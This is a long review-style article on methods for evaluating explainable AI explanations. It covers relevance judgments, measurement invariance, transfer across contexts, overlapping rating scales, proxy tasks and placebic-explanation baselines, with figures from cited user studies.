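Researchers can ask people to choose between explanations instead of rating them. Balog and Radlinski did this in a preliminary study, where voters picked the explanation that best served a stated goal. Choosing reveals preferences that ratings might hide, because voters cannot give every explanation the same score. However, one explanation will win even if none of them is relevant.

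Another option is to make explanations available and record which ones people request, as Deters and colleagues did throughout a program in an earlier study. Requests are better evidence than answers to a direct question because they take some effort. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with simply asking. People tend to accept any explanation offered because they see no downside, which an earlier paper called the "why-not mentality". If researchers ask an open question instead, people have to imagine what they might have wanted. But writing an explanation for every part of a large system is impractical, so for the 2025 paper the researchers surveyed 66 people to identify signs that a user needs an explanation, such as repeatedly entering a wrong password.

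The most direct test of relevance to a goal is whether the explanation helps the user achieve it. A researcher could show rejected loan applicants an explanation, ask what they would change before reapplying, and run the changed applications through the model. If eight of ten applicants who read a counterfactual propose a change that gets them approved, compared with three of ten who saw feature scores, the counterfactual is more useful for getting a loan.

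A poor result is harder to interpret, because the explanation may have lacked the information the applicants needed or presented it in a form they couldn't follow. Ratings are still not a good substitute for the test. Schuff and colleagues cite a comparison in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy on the task.

### Automated scores

Software can score relevance if researchers first decide what an explanation should answer. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) measures how well a text answers basic questions, such as why, how and what if, about each aspect of a system, then averages the results for each type of question. Someone must still decide which type matters to the user, which the paper calls "challenging and somewhat subjective". *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a related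 proposal to check an explanation against a set of all possible questions. That would measure completeness, but an applicant with one question might have to search through many irrelevant answers to find hers.

Language models can instead judge whether an answer fits the particular question. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) used this method to evaluate agents, which are language models that can call XAI tools and turn the results into text. The agents explained the behaviour of three models trained to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In ten of the 41 test cases, the question was why a model did something, for example why it made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

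A language model rated each answer's "query relevance". A 5 meant that the answer dealt with the question directly and completely and contained nothing unnecessary, and a 1 meant that it ignored the question. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. To measure faithfulness, a language model derived five predictions from each answer about what the game-playing model would do if some detail of the game changed. The researchers made each change, ran the model and counted the correct predictions. These are the results for the why-questions:

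| Source of the answer | Query relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of XAI tools | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Language model without tools | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Agent using tools freely | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Agent following fixed steps | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Agent that also tests its claims on the model | 0.99 | 0.54 |

The agent that used tools freely got a perfect relevance score, but only about 12 of 150 predictions based on its answers were correct. Both results are possible because the judge was not told to consider whether the answers were true, and "It made a pickaxe because it wanted iron" answers the question even if it is false.

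Scores at the top of the scale distinguish written answers from raw tool output, but they can't show which written answer is more relevant, because an answer just good enough for a 5 gets the same score as a much better one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are close to the ceiling. Ranking the methods by relevance would put the raw output last, although it was more faithful than three of the four kinds of written answer.

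The perfect scores also don't show that relevance and faithfulness are unrelated in general. Researchers would need answers that vary in relevance to test that, and the written answers hardly varied. The same language model wrote and rated the answers, and no people checked the ratings, so the ratings may have been too lenient. They also cover only relevance to the question, since the model had no information about what the user wanted to do with the answer.

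### When users do not know what they need

Most of these measures rely on users knowing what they are looking for and recognizing it. Xuan and colleagues found that users often cannot do this. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants answered four questions about one applicant's score, including what he could change to reach a score of 50. They looked at explanations of the score, but no single explanation could answer all four questions.

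Feature scores, for example, show which details lowered the applicant's score, but not whether raising or lowering their values would improve it. Four of the nine inferred a direction from the feature scores anyway. One reasoned that because three features had counted against the applicant, their values must be low and he needed to increase them. A person who makes this mistake could sincerely rate the feature scores as highly relevant to getting a higher limit.

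In a follow-up experiment with 316 people, some participants saw only feature scores and a short note about them. They recognized 28.7% of the questions that the scores could not answer. For curves that show how the prediction changes with one feature, the figure was 16.4%. Other participants could first question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation did not contain the answer. This raised recognition to 49.7% for feature scores and 34.3% for the curves.

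People who had used this chatbot also rated the feature scores lower for sufficient detail than people who had not (p < 0.05). Both groups saw the same type of explanation, but the chatbot users had learned what it left out. Ratings of the curves did not differ significantly, and the statement participants rated was about detail, not relevance. Even so, the result suggests that people may rate an explanation favourably partly because they don't know what is missing. When the chatbot also supplied another explanation that answered the question, recognition rose to 65.7% for feature scores, and the ratings for detail recovered.

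Tracking requests does not avoid this problem. In the experiment, 77.5% of participants' questions to the chatbots went beyond the explanation on the screen. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the questions, and it may be higher than in ordinary use because everyone had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. But someone who believes she can already tell from feature scores what to change has no reason to request a counterfactual, so her not asking is poor evidence that she has what she needs.

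Users can also start with the wrong goal. Suppose the loan applicant wants to know how much to save, reads the sentence about $14,000 and gives it 5 out of 5 for relevance. A week later, she checks her statement and finds that she already had $14,000 and the bank had recorded her balance incorrectly. Her rating honestly reflected how relevant the sentence was to her original goal, but she needed a way to contest the decision.

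A researcher could ask the applicant to rate the explanation again later, but by then the outcome of her application could affect her rating. The researcher could instead assign everyone the same goal, such as finding an error in the bank's data. This makes the results easier to compare, but participants may care about something else. Asking people for their goal both before and after they read the explanation would at least show how often their goals change.

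## How measures change with user, task and domain

Suppose the rejected loan applicant and the bank's credit analyst both look at the SHAP scores for her application and rate how understandable they are. She gives them 2 out of 5 and he gives them 4. The change of reader can matter in three ways:

- The importance of the quality may change. The analyst has training and time, so a chart that is hard to read costs him little, and the bank could give understandability less weight when it chooses explanations for analysts.
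- The level of the quality may change. The analyst may really understand the scores better than the applicant does.
- The meaning of the question may change. The analyst may be judging whether the chart is legible, while the applicant is judging whether she knows why the bank denied her.

If only the importance differs, researchers can keep their scores and weight them differently. If the level differs, they need a separate score for each kind of reader. If the meaning differs, they can't compare the 2 with the 4 at all.

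### How much each quality matters

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, ran two surveys on which qualities of an explanation matter for which purpose. One went to 35 XAI experts, nearly all of them researchers. Each expert considered one of five AI applications, assigned at random: personal investment, loan evaluation, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. The survey described up to six reasons for wanting an explanation: improving the model, assessing what it can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting its behaviour, learning about the subject, and auditing the model.

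For each purpose, the experts rated the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5. The criteria were faithfulness, completeness, stability (similar cases get similar explanations), compactness, comprehensibility, actionability, interactivity, personalization, novelty, coherence with what the user already knows, communication of the AI's uncertainty, and translucence (openness about the explanation's limits).

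The other survey went to 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets. They rated the same criteria, but only for the investment application and not for the purpose of improving the model. They first learned the criteria through exercises about film recommendations, which the researchers designed for people unfamiliar with XAI.

These are some of the average ratings for both groups together:

| Criterion | Assessing what the AI can do | Making a decision | Auditing |
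|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Communication of uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Compactness | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |

Completeness ranks near the bottom of the 12 criteria for someone making a decision and third for an auditor. Faithfulness was rated highest overall, but people who only wanted to find out what an AI can do would give up some of it for an explanation that is easy to understand.

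Among the experts, the relative importance of the criteria varied with the purpose (p = 0.038) but not significantly with the application. Only about seven experts rated each application, so the survey could easily have missed a difference, and it doesn't establish that researchers can reuse one set of priorities for loans and for medicine. Liao and colleagues also chose only high-stakes applications, so the result may not hold for film recommendations.

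The experts and the crowd workers disagreed most about personalization. For adjusting an AI's behaviour, the crowd workers rated it 4.09 and the experts 2.94. The experts valued interactivity more than the crowd workers did, rating it 4.29 against 3.81 for making decisions. This may be because experts imagine users questioning the system until they find what they need, while users would rather have the system give them a suitable explanation straight away. Liao and colleagues also warn that the two groups may have understood these criteria differently, which would explain part of the difference in ratings.

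Both surveys recorded opinions about imagined situations. Someone who rates compactness 2.84 for auditing might still give up halfway through a forty-page explanation.

### When the quality itself changes

The same people can report different levels of trust when the task changes. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes a survey of 57 acute care clinicians. While 75% said they would trust AI for stable patients on a ward, only 44% said so for critically ill patients in intensive care, and strong distrust rose from 2% to 12%. The same clinicians answered about both kinds of patient, so the drop cannot come from differences between groups of raters. A hospital that measured trust only for stable ward patients would overestimate trust in AI for intensive care.

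The effect of the user's expertise is less clear. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies of explanations from real AI models. In 25 of them, the participants had different amounts of medical experience, but few of these studies analysed whether it made a difference. Four studies in the review related experience to how well people did the task, and their results conflict:

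- Senior physicians did better than junior ones.
- Residents, who are still in training, did better than specialists when neither had AI support.
- Experience made no significant difference.
- The most experienced clinicians gained most when explanations were added to the AI's advice, and the least experienced lost most.

In the second result, six residents were right 83% of the time and ten specialists 76% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the residents may have tried harder because they saw the study as a chance to test themselves. The fourth result is the most important for evaluation, because an average over all clinicians could hide a benefit to one group and harm to another. The review therefore recommends reporting results separately by level of experience.

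The difficulty of the case matters too. Two studies found that clinicians considered explanations more useful for harder cases, and one found the opposite. Small samples make such conflicts hard to resolve. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the review, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

Only three of the 82 studies looked at how people with a particular health condition used explanations. Good scores from clinicians are therefore little help to a hospital that wants to show the same explanations to patients, who may know much less about medicine but more about their own symptoms.

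A listener's knowledge can also make an explanation worse. In an example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), Alice answers Bob's question about her tan by mentioning a trip to Rome. If Bob knows that it rained in Rome all week, her answer is a poorer explanation for him than for someone who doesn't. Even experts with the same training may disagree about an explanation because each knows different facts about the case.

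### When two groups read one question differently

One study in the healthcare review asked people to rate the statement "I understood the explanations within the context of my work." A clinician would probably take this to mean that she could use the explanations when treating patients. A patient who drives a bus, if given the same statement, might wonder what his diagnosis has to do with driving, or decide that "work" means managing his illness. He could understand the explanations as well as the clinician does and still rate the statement lower.

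Researchers call a question measurement invariant if this doesn't happen. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition, which William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of answers, X is the answer, ξ is the construct (here, understanding), y is a particular level of it, and g is the group. The equation means that clinicians and patients with the same level of understanding have the same distribution of answers. Without this property, a difference in scores between the groups could come from the question instead of a difference in understanding.

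To test for invariance, researchers usually assume that each answer depends on the construct in a straight line:

answer = intercept + loading × understanding + error

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on understanding. The intercept is the average answer from people with average understanding. Suppose the loading is 0.8 in both groups, but the intercept is 3.5 for clinicians and 2.7 for patients because the word "work" puts patients off. If the clinicians' understanding is average (0) and the patients' is somewhat better (0.5), the clinicians' mean rating will be 3.5 and the patients' will be 2.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.1. A researcher comparing these means would wrongly conclude that the clinicians understood more.

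There are three common levels of invariance, and each allows more comparisons than the one before:

| Level | What is the same in both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which construct | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

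*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, describes the usual procedure. Researchers fit a series of models, each of which forces more of these numbers to be equal in both groups, and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse. If the fit worsens when they make the intercepts equal, one group systematically gives higher or lower answers to some questions for reasons other than the construct.

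The procedure needs several questions about the same construct. If patients score lower than clinicians on the statement about work but equally on five others, that statement is probably biased. With only one question, the researcher cannot tell a lower intercept from lower understanding. Even with six, the test would miss a bias that lowered patients' answers to all of them equally, because the scores would look the same if patients really understood less.

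Researchers have recently begun to run such tests on questionnaires about AI. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) tested a trust scale on people of different nationalities. The loadings were consistent across countries, but the researchers had to let the intercepts of some questions differ, so a simple comparison of national averages could mislead. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) established scalar invariance for a reliance questionnaire across gender, field of study and whether the students' parents had gone to university. The researchers believe this is the first such result for a measure of students' reliance on generative AI. Neither study compared people in different roles, such as clinicians and patients, where the wording of the questions is more likely to cause problems.

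Interviews can catch some problems earlier. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) translated a ten-question scale for explanation quality into Italian, had it translated back into English, and asked Italian users what the questions meant to them. The users understood the questions fully. This is good evidence that the Italian version makes sense, but it doesn't show that an average of 4 means the same in Italian as in English.

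### One name for different questions

In healthcare, researchers could rarely test invariance, because the test requires both groups to answer the same questions. In their review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that researchers in most studies wrote their own questions and almost none reused questions from earlier work. The reviewers therefore sorted the questions by content rather than by the original researchers' labels. Understanding was the most commonly measured property, in 33 of the 82 studies, followed by trust in 30 or 31 (the review gives both numbers). Only 11 studies measured satisfaction, and two measured reliance.

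The wording within each property varied a great deal:

| Property | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Is this chart of all the patients easy to interpret? | Do I know when and why the AI may be wrong? |
| Trust | Is the system trustworthy for diagnosing brain tumours? | Does the explanation add to my trust in the predictions? |
| Relevance to the task | Does the explanation help me decide what to do? | Is it important to me to know the mathematics behind the recommendation? |

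(The questions are paraphrased.) A clinician could easily read the chart without knowing when the AI fails, so the review distinguishes understanding the explanation from understanding the model. The last question in the table is more unusual because it is about what the clinician wants to know, and her answer would be the same even if the explanation contained no mathematics.

The review concludes that satisfaction matters less in healthcare than general frameworks suggest, because healthcare researchers measured it much less often than understanding or trust. The counts are weak evidence, since what researchers chose to measure may not be what clinicians value. They also depend on how the review classified the questions. For example, Löfström and colleagues define satisfaction as the feeling of understanding, which the review counts as understanding.

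Studies of patients may measure trust in something different from studies of clinicians. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* used statements such as "I trust the medical decisions made in this situation", along with questions about whether the doctor was competent. The patients were judging a doctor who uses AI, whereas the clinicians in the review were judging the AI. If patients averaged 5 out of 7 and clinicians 4, the difference would not show that patients trust the AI more.

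### A reliable result that fails the following year

In *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) used data from maize trials at many locations in North America to test whether results that are consistent in one setting hold in another. The study treats explanations as scientific findings about what affects a crop, and no users rated them. But it measures consistency within a context separately from transfer to a new one, which user studies of explanations seldom do.

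Each explanation was a list of 16 numbers, one for each environmental condition, such as heat during flowering or the water available to the plants. A number's sign showed whether the condition went with higher or lower values, and its size showed how much the condition mattered. The researchers built one explanation from five years of trials and another from the following year, then compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

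The explanations carried over well for the simpler of two questions, which conditions affect the average yield at a location, with a median similarity of 0.83 over five test years. For the harder question, which conditions change the effect of a plant's genes on its yield, the median was only 0.30.

Poor measurement might have caused the low figure. To check, the researchers randomly divided the maize varieties at each location into two halves and estimated the genetic effect separately in each. The correlation between the two sets of estimates, r_half, was 0.554. Since each half contains only half the data, this understates the reliability of the full set, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for it:

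r_full = 2 × r_half / (1 + r_half) = 1.108 / 1.554 = 0.713

So the researchers could measure the genetic effect fairly reliably, but the explanation did not transfer better when the measurement was more reliable. In 2019, r_half was only 0.352, yet the explanation matched the earlier years closely, at 0.822. In 2020, r_half rose to 0.798 and the match fell to 0.006.

They also rebuilt the explanations from resampled data to see how much they varied within one context:

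| Test year | Similarity within the same context | Similarity between earlier years and the test year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 2021 | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 2022 | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2023 | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.18 |

Someone who had seen only the middle column would have considered these explanations dependable. Before a final test on 2024, the researchers fixed their methods and predicted a similarity of 0.831 for the simpler question. The actual similarity was close, at 0.811, but it was again low for the harder question, at 0.271.

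Detailed explanations sometimes transfer. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi asked the harder question about grain moisture instead of yield, the median similarity was 0.86. They cannot say why the result for yield was different. The relationships may have changed from year to year, or refitting the models and estimating from few locations may have caused part of the gap. The study covers one crop and only a few years.

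The result also depended on the test method. When the researchers mixed all the years and split the locations at random, the similarity for the harder yield question rose from 0.30 to 0.51. Researchers running a hospital study could make the same mistake by pooling clinicians from five hospitals and testing on a random fifth of them. To learn whether a result holds in a new hospital, they would have to keep one whole hospital for testing.

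### Testing in every setting or scoring once

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that a good explanation fits the recipient's mental model, so its quality depends on the recipient, their goal and the circumstances. This seems to mean that researchers should evaluate explanations in each setting where people will use them. The clinicians' falling trust and the maize results both support this. But nobody could test every setting, because even if each of the six components of a context had only three variants, there would be 729 contexts.

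To reduce the work, Liao and colleagues propose scoring an XAI method once on every criterion, then using their importance ratings as weights for each purpose. Suppose one method scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for comprehensibility, another scores the reverse, and the two are equal on every other criterion. For auditing, where completeness is rated 4.28 and comprehensibility 3.60, the weighted sum of the two criteria is 5.65 for the more complete method (0.9 × 4.28 + 0.5 × 3.60) and 5.38 for the more comprehensible one. For assessing what an AI can do, the sums are 5.23 and 5.54, so the more comprehensible method scores higher.

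This handles changes in importance well, but it assumes that the scores themselves stay the same. The comprehensible method might score 0.9 for comprehensibility with machine learning engineers but 0.4 with loan applicants, in which case it would lose for both purposes. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* avoids this assumption by having each group of target users rate how well they understand a model's inputs.

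Scoring an explanation only once works better for properties that don't depend on the reader. If the model, the data and the definition of faithfulness are fixed, a faithfulness score is the same for an applicant and an analyst. The bank still has to recompute the score when it retrains its model, and the right definition may depend on how the explanation is used, as it does for adverse action notices.

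The same trust questionnaire can detect differences in performance in several domains. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave the 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues to 270 Americans who had read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust was higher when the system performed well: 4.55 against 2.95 for the car, 5.03 against 3.38 for the assistant and 4.66 against 2.66 for the medical app. However, the experiment doesn't establish that a score of 4.6 represents the same level of trust in a car as in a medical app. Establishing that would require a test of measurement invariance.

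Other researchers prefer to write a new scale for each domain. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) wrote one for health in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* because existing questionnaires were about technology in general. A specialized scale can cover things that matter only in health, but its scores are harder to compare with those from other fields. Adding a few shared questions would preserve some comparability and let researchers test whether everyone understands those questions the same way.

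The healthcare review's guidance combines the two positions. Researchers first consider the medical task and the users, then the AI, its purpose and the design of the explanation, and use these to choose which properties to measure. They look for existing measures, compute those that don't need users, and use the users' limited time for the most important remaining properties. If a clinician has five minutes, a 20-question survey is too long. Before finalizing their choice, researchers check that it still fits the study's aims. This is a sensible way to use clinicians' limited time, but Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues based the advice on what to measure on what earlier researchers had measured. They say that others still need to test whether it leads to better evaluations.

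## Why measures still disagree in one fixed setting

Researchers can keep the users, the domain and the AI the same and still get conflicting results from their measures. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three popular kinds of saliency map in one experiment with 166 people. They used the three families of measures common in the field: users' ratings, tests of what users can do, and computed metrics. According to Baer and colleagues, who review the experiment, no one kind of map came out best on all three.

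Some disagreement is expected, because a map can be pleasant to look at and still be unfaithful to the model. Nearly identical ratings of different qualities, or conflicting measures of the same quality, are more worrying.

### Ratings that merge

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues asked 166 online shoppers to compare two ways of explaining why an AI considers a product review fake or genuine. One was a short text from a language model. In one example, the reason given was that a reviewer had bought the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. The other highlighted the words that mattered most to a classifier. Each participant saw both explanations side by side for six reviews, producing 996 sets of ratings.

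A set had 13 questions about six qualities: understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (the mental effort needed to understand the explanation). Participants answered each question on a five-point scale from "much better" for the text to "much better" for the highlighting. On average, they favoured the text on all six qualities.

The questions about each quality gave consistent answers, with Cronbach's alphas from 0.71 to 0.88. But the qualities themselves were almost impossible to tell apart. The table gives some of the correlations between them, which Naveed and colleagues estimated with a factor analysis that allows for random noise in the answers:

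| Pair of qualities | Correlation | Fornell–Larcker limit | HTMT ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and understandability | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Trust and understandability | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Trust and decision support | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Understandability and persuasiveness | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Understandability and cognitive load | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

The Fornell–Larcker criterion tests discriminant validity by requiring each quality to be more closely related to its own questions than to any other quality. It uses the average variance extracted, which is the share of the variation in the answers that the quality accounts for. This was 0.75 for satisfaction and 0.71 for understandability. The square roots, 0.87 and 0.84, are roughly the correlations between a typical question and the quality behind it. To meet the criterion, the correlation between the two qualities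 has to be lower than both square roots, but it was 0.99.

The heterotrait–monotrait (HTMT) ratio compares the answers more directly:

HTMT = average correlation between questions about different qualities ÷ √(average correlation within the first quality × average correlation within the second)

The reported alphas imply that the two satisfaction questions correlated at about 0.75 with each other, and the three understandability questions at about 0.71. The square root of their product is 0.73, so a ratio of 0.99 means that a satisfaction question and an understandability question correlated at about 0.72 on average. Someone's answer about satisfaction predicted their answer about understanding as well as another question about understanding would have. Researchers usually want the ratio below 0.85 or 0.90. All ten pairs among the first five qualities exceeded 0.85 and also failed the Fornell–Larcker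 criterion, and only cognitive load was distinct from the other qualities.

Naveed and colleagues think the overlap is consistent with a halo effect, in which a person's overall impression influences every answer. A participant who enjoyed reading the text might rate it higher for trust without thinking about trust separately.

Some questions also overlap in meaning. One trust question is about believing that the AI made the right decision, and one persuasiveness question is about being convinced that the review was or wasn't fake. Once the AI has called a review fake, these are almost the same question. But shared meaning doesn't explain the highest correlation well, because people can easily find an explanation clear without being satisfied with it.

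The qualities may also depend on each other, since people are likely to be more satisfied with something they understand. The fake-review experiment did unusually little to separate them, because the language model had classified all six reviews correctly. A clear explanation of a wrong verdict could have raised understanding and lowered trust at the same time, as the real rules of the bail model presumably did for the law students.

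The comparative scale probably inflated the correlations between qualities further. A participant who preferred the text could choose "much better" for it eleven times in a row and seem to have strong views about five qualities. Each participant also gave six sets of ratings, so a general preference for text counted six times. Only the cognitive load questions required someone who favored the text to choose the other end of the scale. Participants who missed this reversal would have lowered the correlations between cognitive load and the other qualities, so cognitive load may look more distinct than it is.

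The scale can't fully account for the disagreement, though. Baer and colleagues had people rate a single explanation format instead of comparing two. The five self-ratings still correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but none correlated above 0.24 with the number of AI decisions a participant predicted correctly. In separate analyses for each level of explanation correctness, the ratings were related to prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

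Naveed and colleagues kept all six qualities in their analysis despite the overlap, because the questions about each quality were reliable and agreed with one another, and because earlier researchers treat the qualities as different and useful for designers. The first reason is weak, since eleven questions about a single attitude would also give high alphas under any grouping. The second supports keeping the ideas separate, but doesn't show that this questionnaire measured them separately. Naveed and colleagues do describe differences between the qualities as provisional.

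The main result, that people preferred the text, holds despite this problem. However, the six significant results are closer to two results, one about general preference and one about effort. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average was 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust, but this difference doesn't show that the text improved satisfaction more than trust.

### A proxy task and the decision it stands for

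Two tests of understanding can also give conflicting results for the same person, even with the same AI and the same explanations. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

A larger problem arises when the test replaces the user's real task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, studied a simulated AI that helps people judge whether fat makes up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. They set the AI to be right on 18 of 24 pictures (75%).

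The AI's explanation was either four similar plates with known fat content or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. Both kinds could reveal a mistake. In one case, the AI showed four plates of sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce for a picture of churros with chocolate. In another, it listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and the explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who received explanations saw 12 pictures with each kind of explanation.

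| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the food** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Researchers who ran only the proxy task would choose the similar plates for their app, because people trusted and preferred them. If they asked the same questions after the real task, they would choose the list. If they cared most about whether people catch the AI's mistakes, they would choose the similar plates, even though people trusted them less in the real task.

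The differences in trust are small (0.15 and 0.24 points), but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and the main results were again significant. The mismatch between trust and performance appears only when the AI was wrong, since overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

The experiments also differed in ways other than the task. People earned $2 for the proxy task and $5 for the real one. The explanations in the real task included the AI's recommendation, and the researchers asked about trust every four pictures instead of every twelve. These differences seem unlikely to reverse people's preferences, but the design doesn't rule that out.

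Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the real cause is mental effort. People in the proxy task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, so they favoured the kind that was easier to use. They rated the list as more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). In the real task, where people judged the food themselves, they could skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. They may have done this more often with the list, or also thought that an AI with a more demanding explanation was more competent. This account fits the results, but the researchers did not report a measure of effort for the real task.

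*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of saliency maps, accepts that results from proxy tasks can differ from those of real decisions, but argues that proxy tasks can be very informative about whether the maps help developers or people who check the safety of an AI. This is reasonable because predicting what a model will do or finding its biases is part of these people's job, so for them judging the food might be the proxy task.

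### When asking changes the answer

Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people, most of them graduate students, do the real task in person while thinking aloud, a common method for studying how people reason. Their answers resembled those from the proxy task. Eight of the 11 preferred the similar plates, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand.

If 37% of people preferred the similar plates, as in the online version of the real task, eight or more out of 11 would do so only about 2% of the time, so chance is not a convincing explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think that having to talk about the explanations made people study them more closely, as the proxy task had. But students in a laboratory may also differ from paid online workers, and no group of students did the task in silence.

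There was another difference from the online results. Many of the 11 said that the similar plates made mistakes easier to find, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often with those plates. Some overlooked that the main picture showed a different food, and others thought it was similar enough. From interviews alone, it would have seemed that the similar plates protected these people from mistakes.

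Less obvious interruptions may have similar effects. In the online proxy task, participants had to say after every picture whether the AI had used appropriate examples or ingredients, which gave them another reason to inspect the explanation. Naveed and colleagues made participants spend at least two minutes on each review so that they paid attention. Few shoppers would spend that long checking whether a review is fake, so the ratings come from people who read the explanations unusually carefully.

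Measures of reliance that require a first answer have the same problem, because giving one can change how the person uses the advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of studies of AI-assisted decisions, reports that doing the task before seeing the explanation can prepare people mentally but can also anchor them to their first answer and make them engage less with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer first. A researcher who adds this step to measure reliance more precisely may therefore measure it in a different situation from the one she wants to study.

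### The choice of baseline

In the food experiment, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Recommendations with explanations raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over having no AI, but the explanations added only 6 of those points. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticize a well-known experiment with five anaesthesiologists for comparing explained recommendations only with having no AI. The experiment showed that an AI with SHAP explanations helped the doctors, but not whether the explanations contributed anything.

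Comparing explained recommendations with unexplained ones solves that problem, but people may respond to the presence of an explanation, whatever it contains. In Langer's 1978 experiment, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which adds no information.

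In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) were, as far as they knew, the first to test this with an intelligent system. They gave 30 people with a background in IT a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Participants had to plan a diet for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third learned that the app used her details to calculate her calorie needs and create a plan.

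| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Of these, strongly agreed that they did | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The real explanations increased the number of people who trusted the algorithm from two to ten compared with no explanation, but from nine to ten compared with placebic explanations. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were too small. They recommend using a placebic baseline, alone or with the usual no-explanation baseline, so that researchers can attribute an effect to the content of the explanation.

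The placebic explanations also had some content. One was that following the recommendation would give participants the best result, since the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is circular, but the promise could persuade someone to choose the salad, and four people gave the best possible result as their motive. A cleaner test would have made the same promise to all participants.

Later experiments do not consistently find a placebo effect. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert compared real explanations, placebic explanations and no explanation with 37 teenagers on a website that recommends maths exercises. The placebic version said that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation, and it made no significant difference to trust. The real version told students how many attempts they would probably need and how many their peers had needed, and it raised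 trust compared with both baselines.

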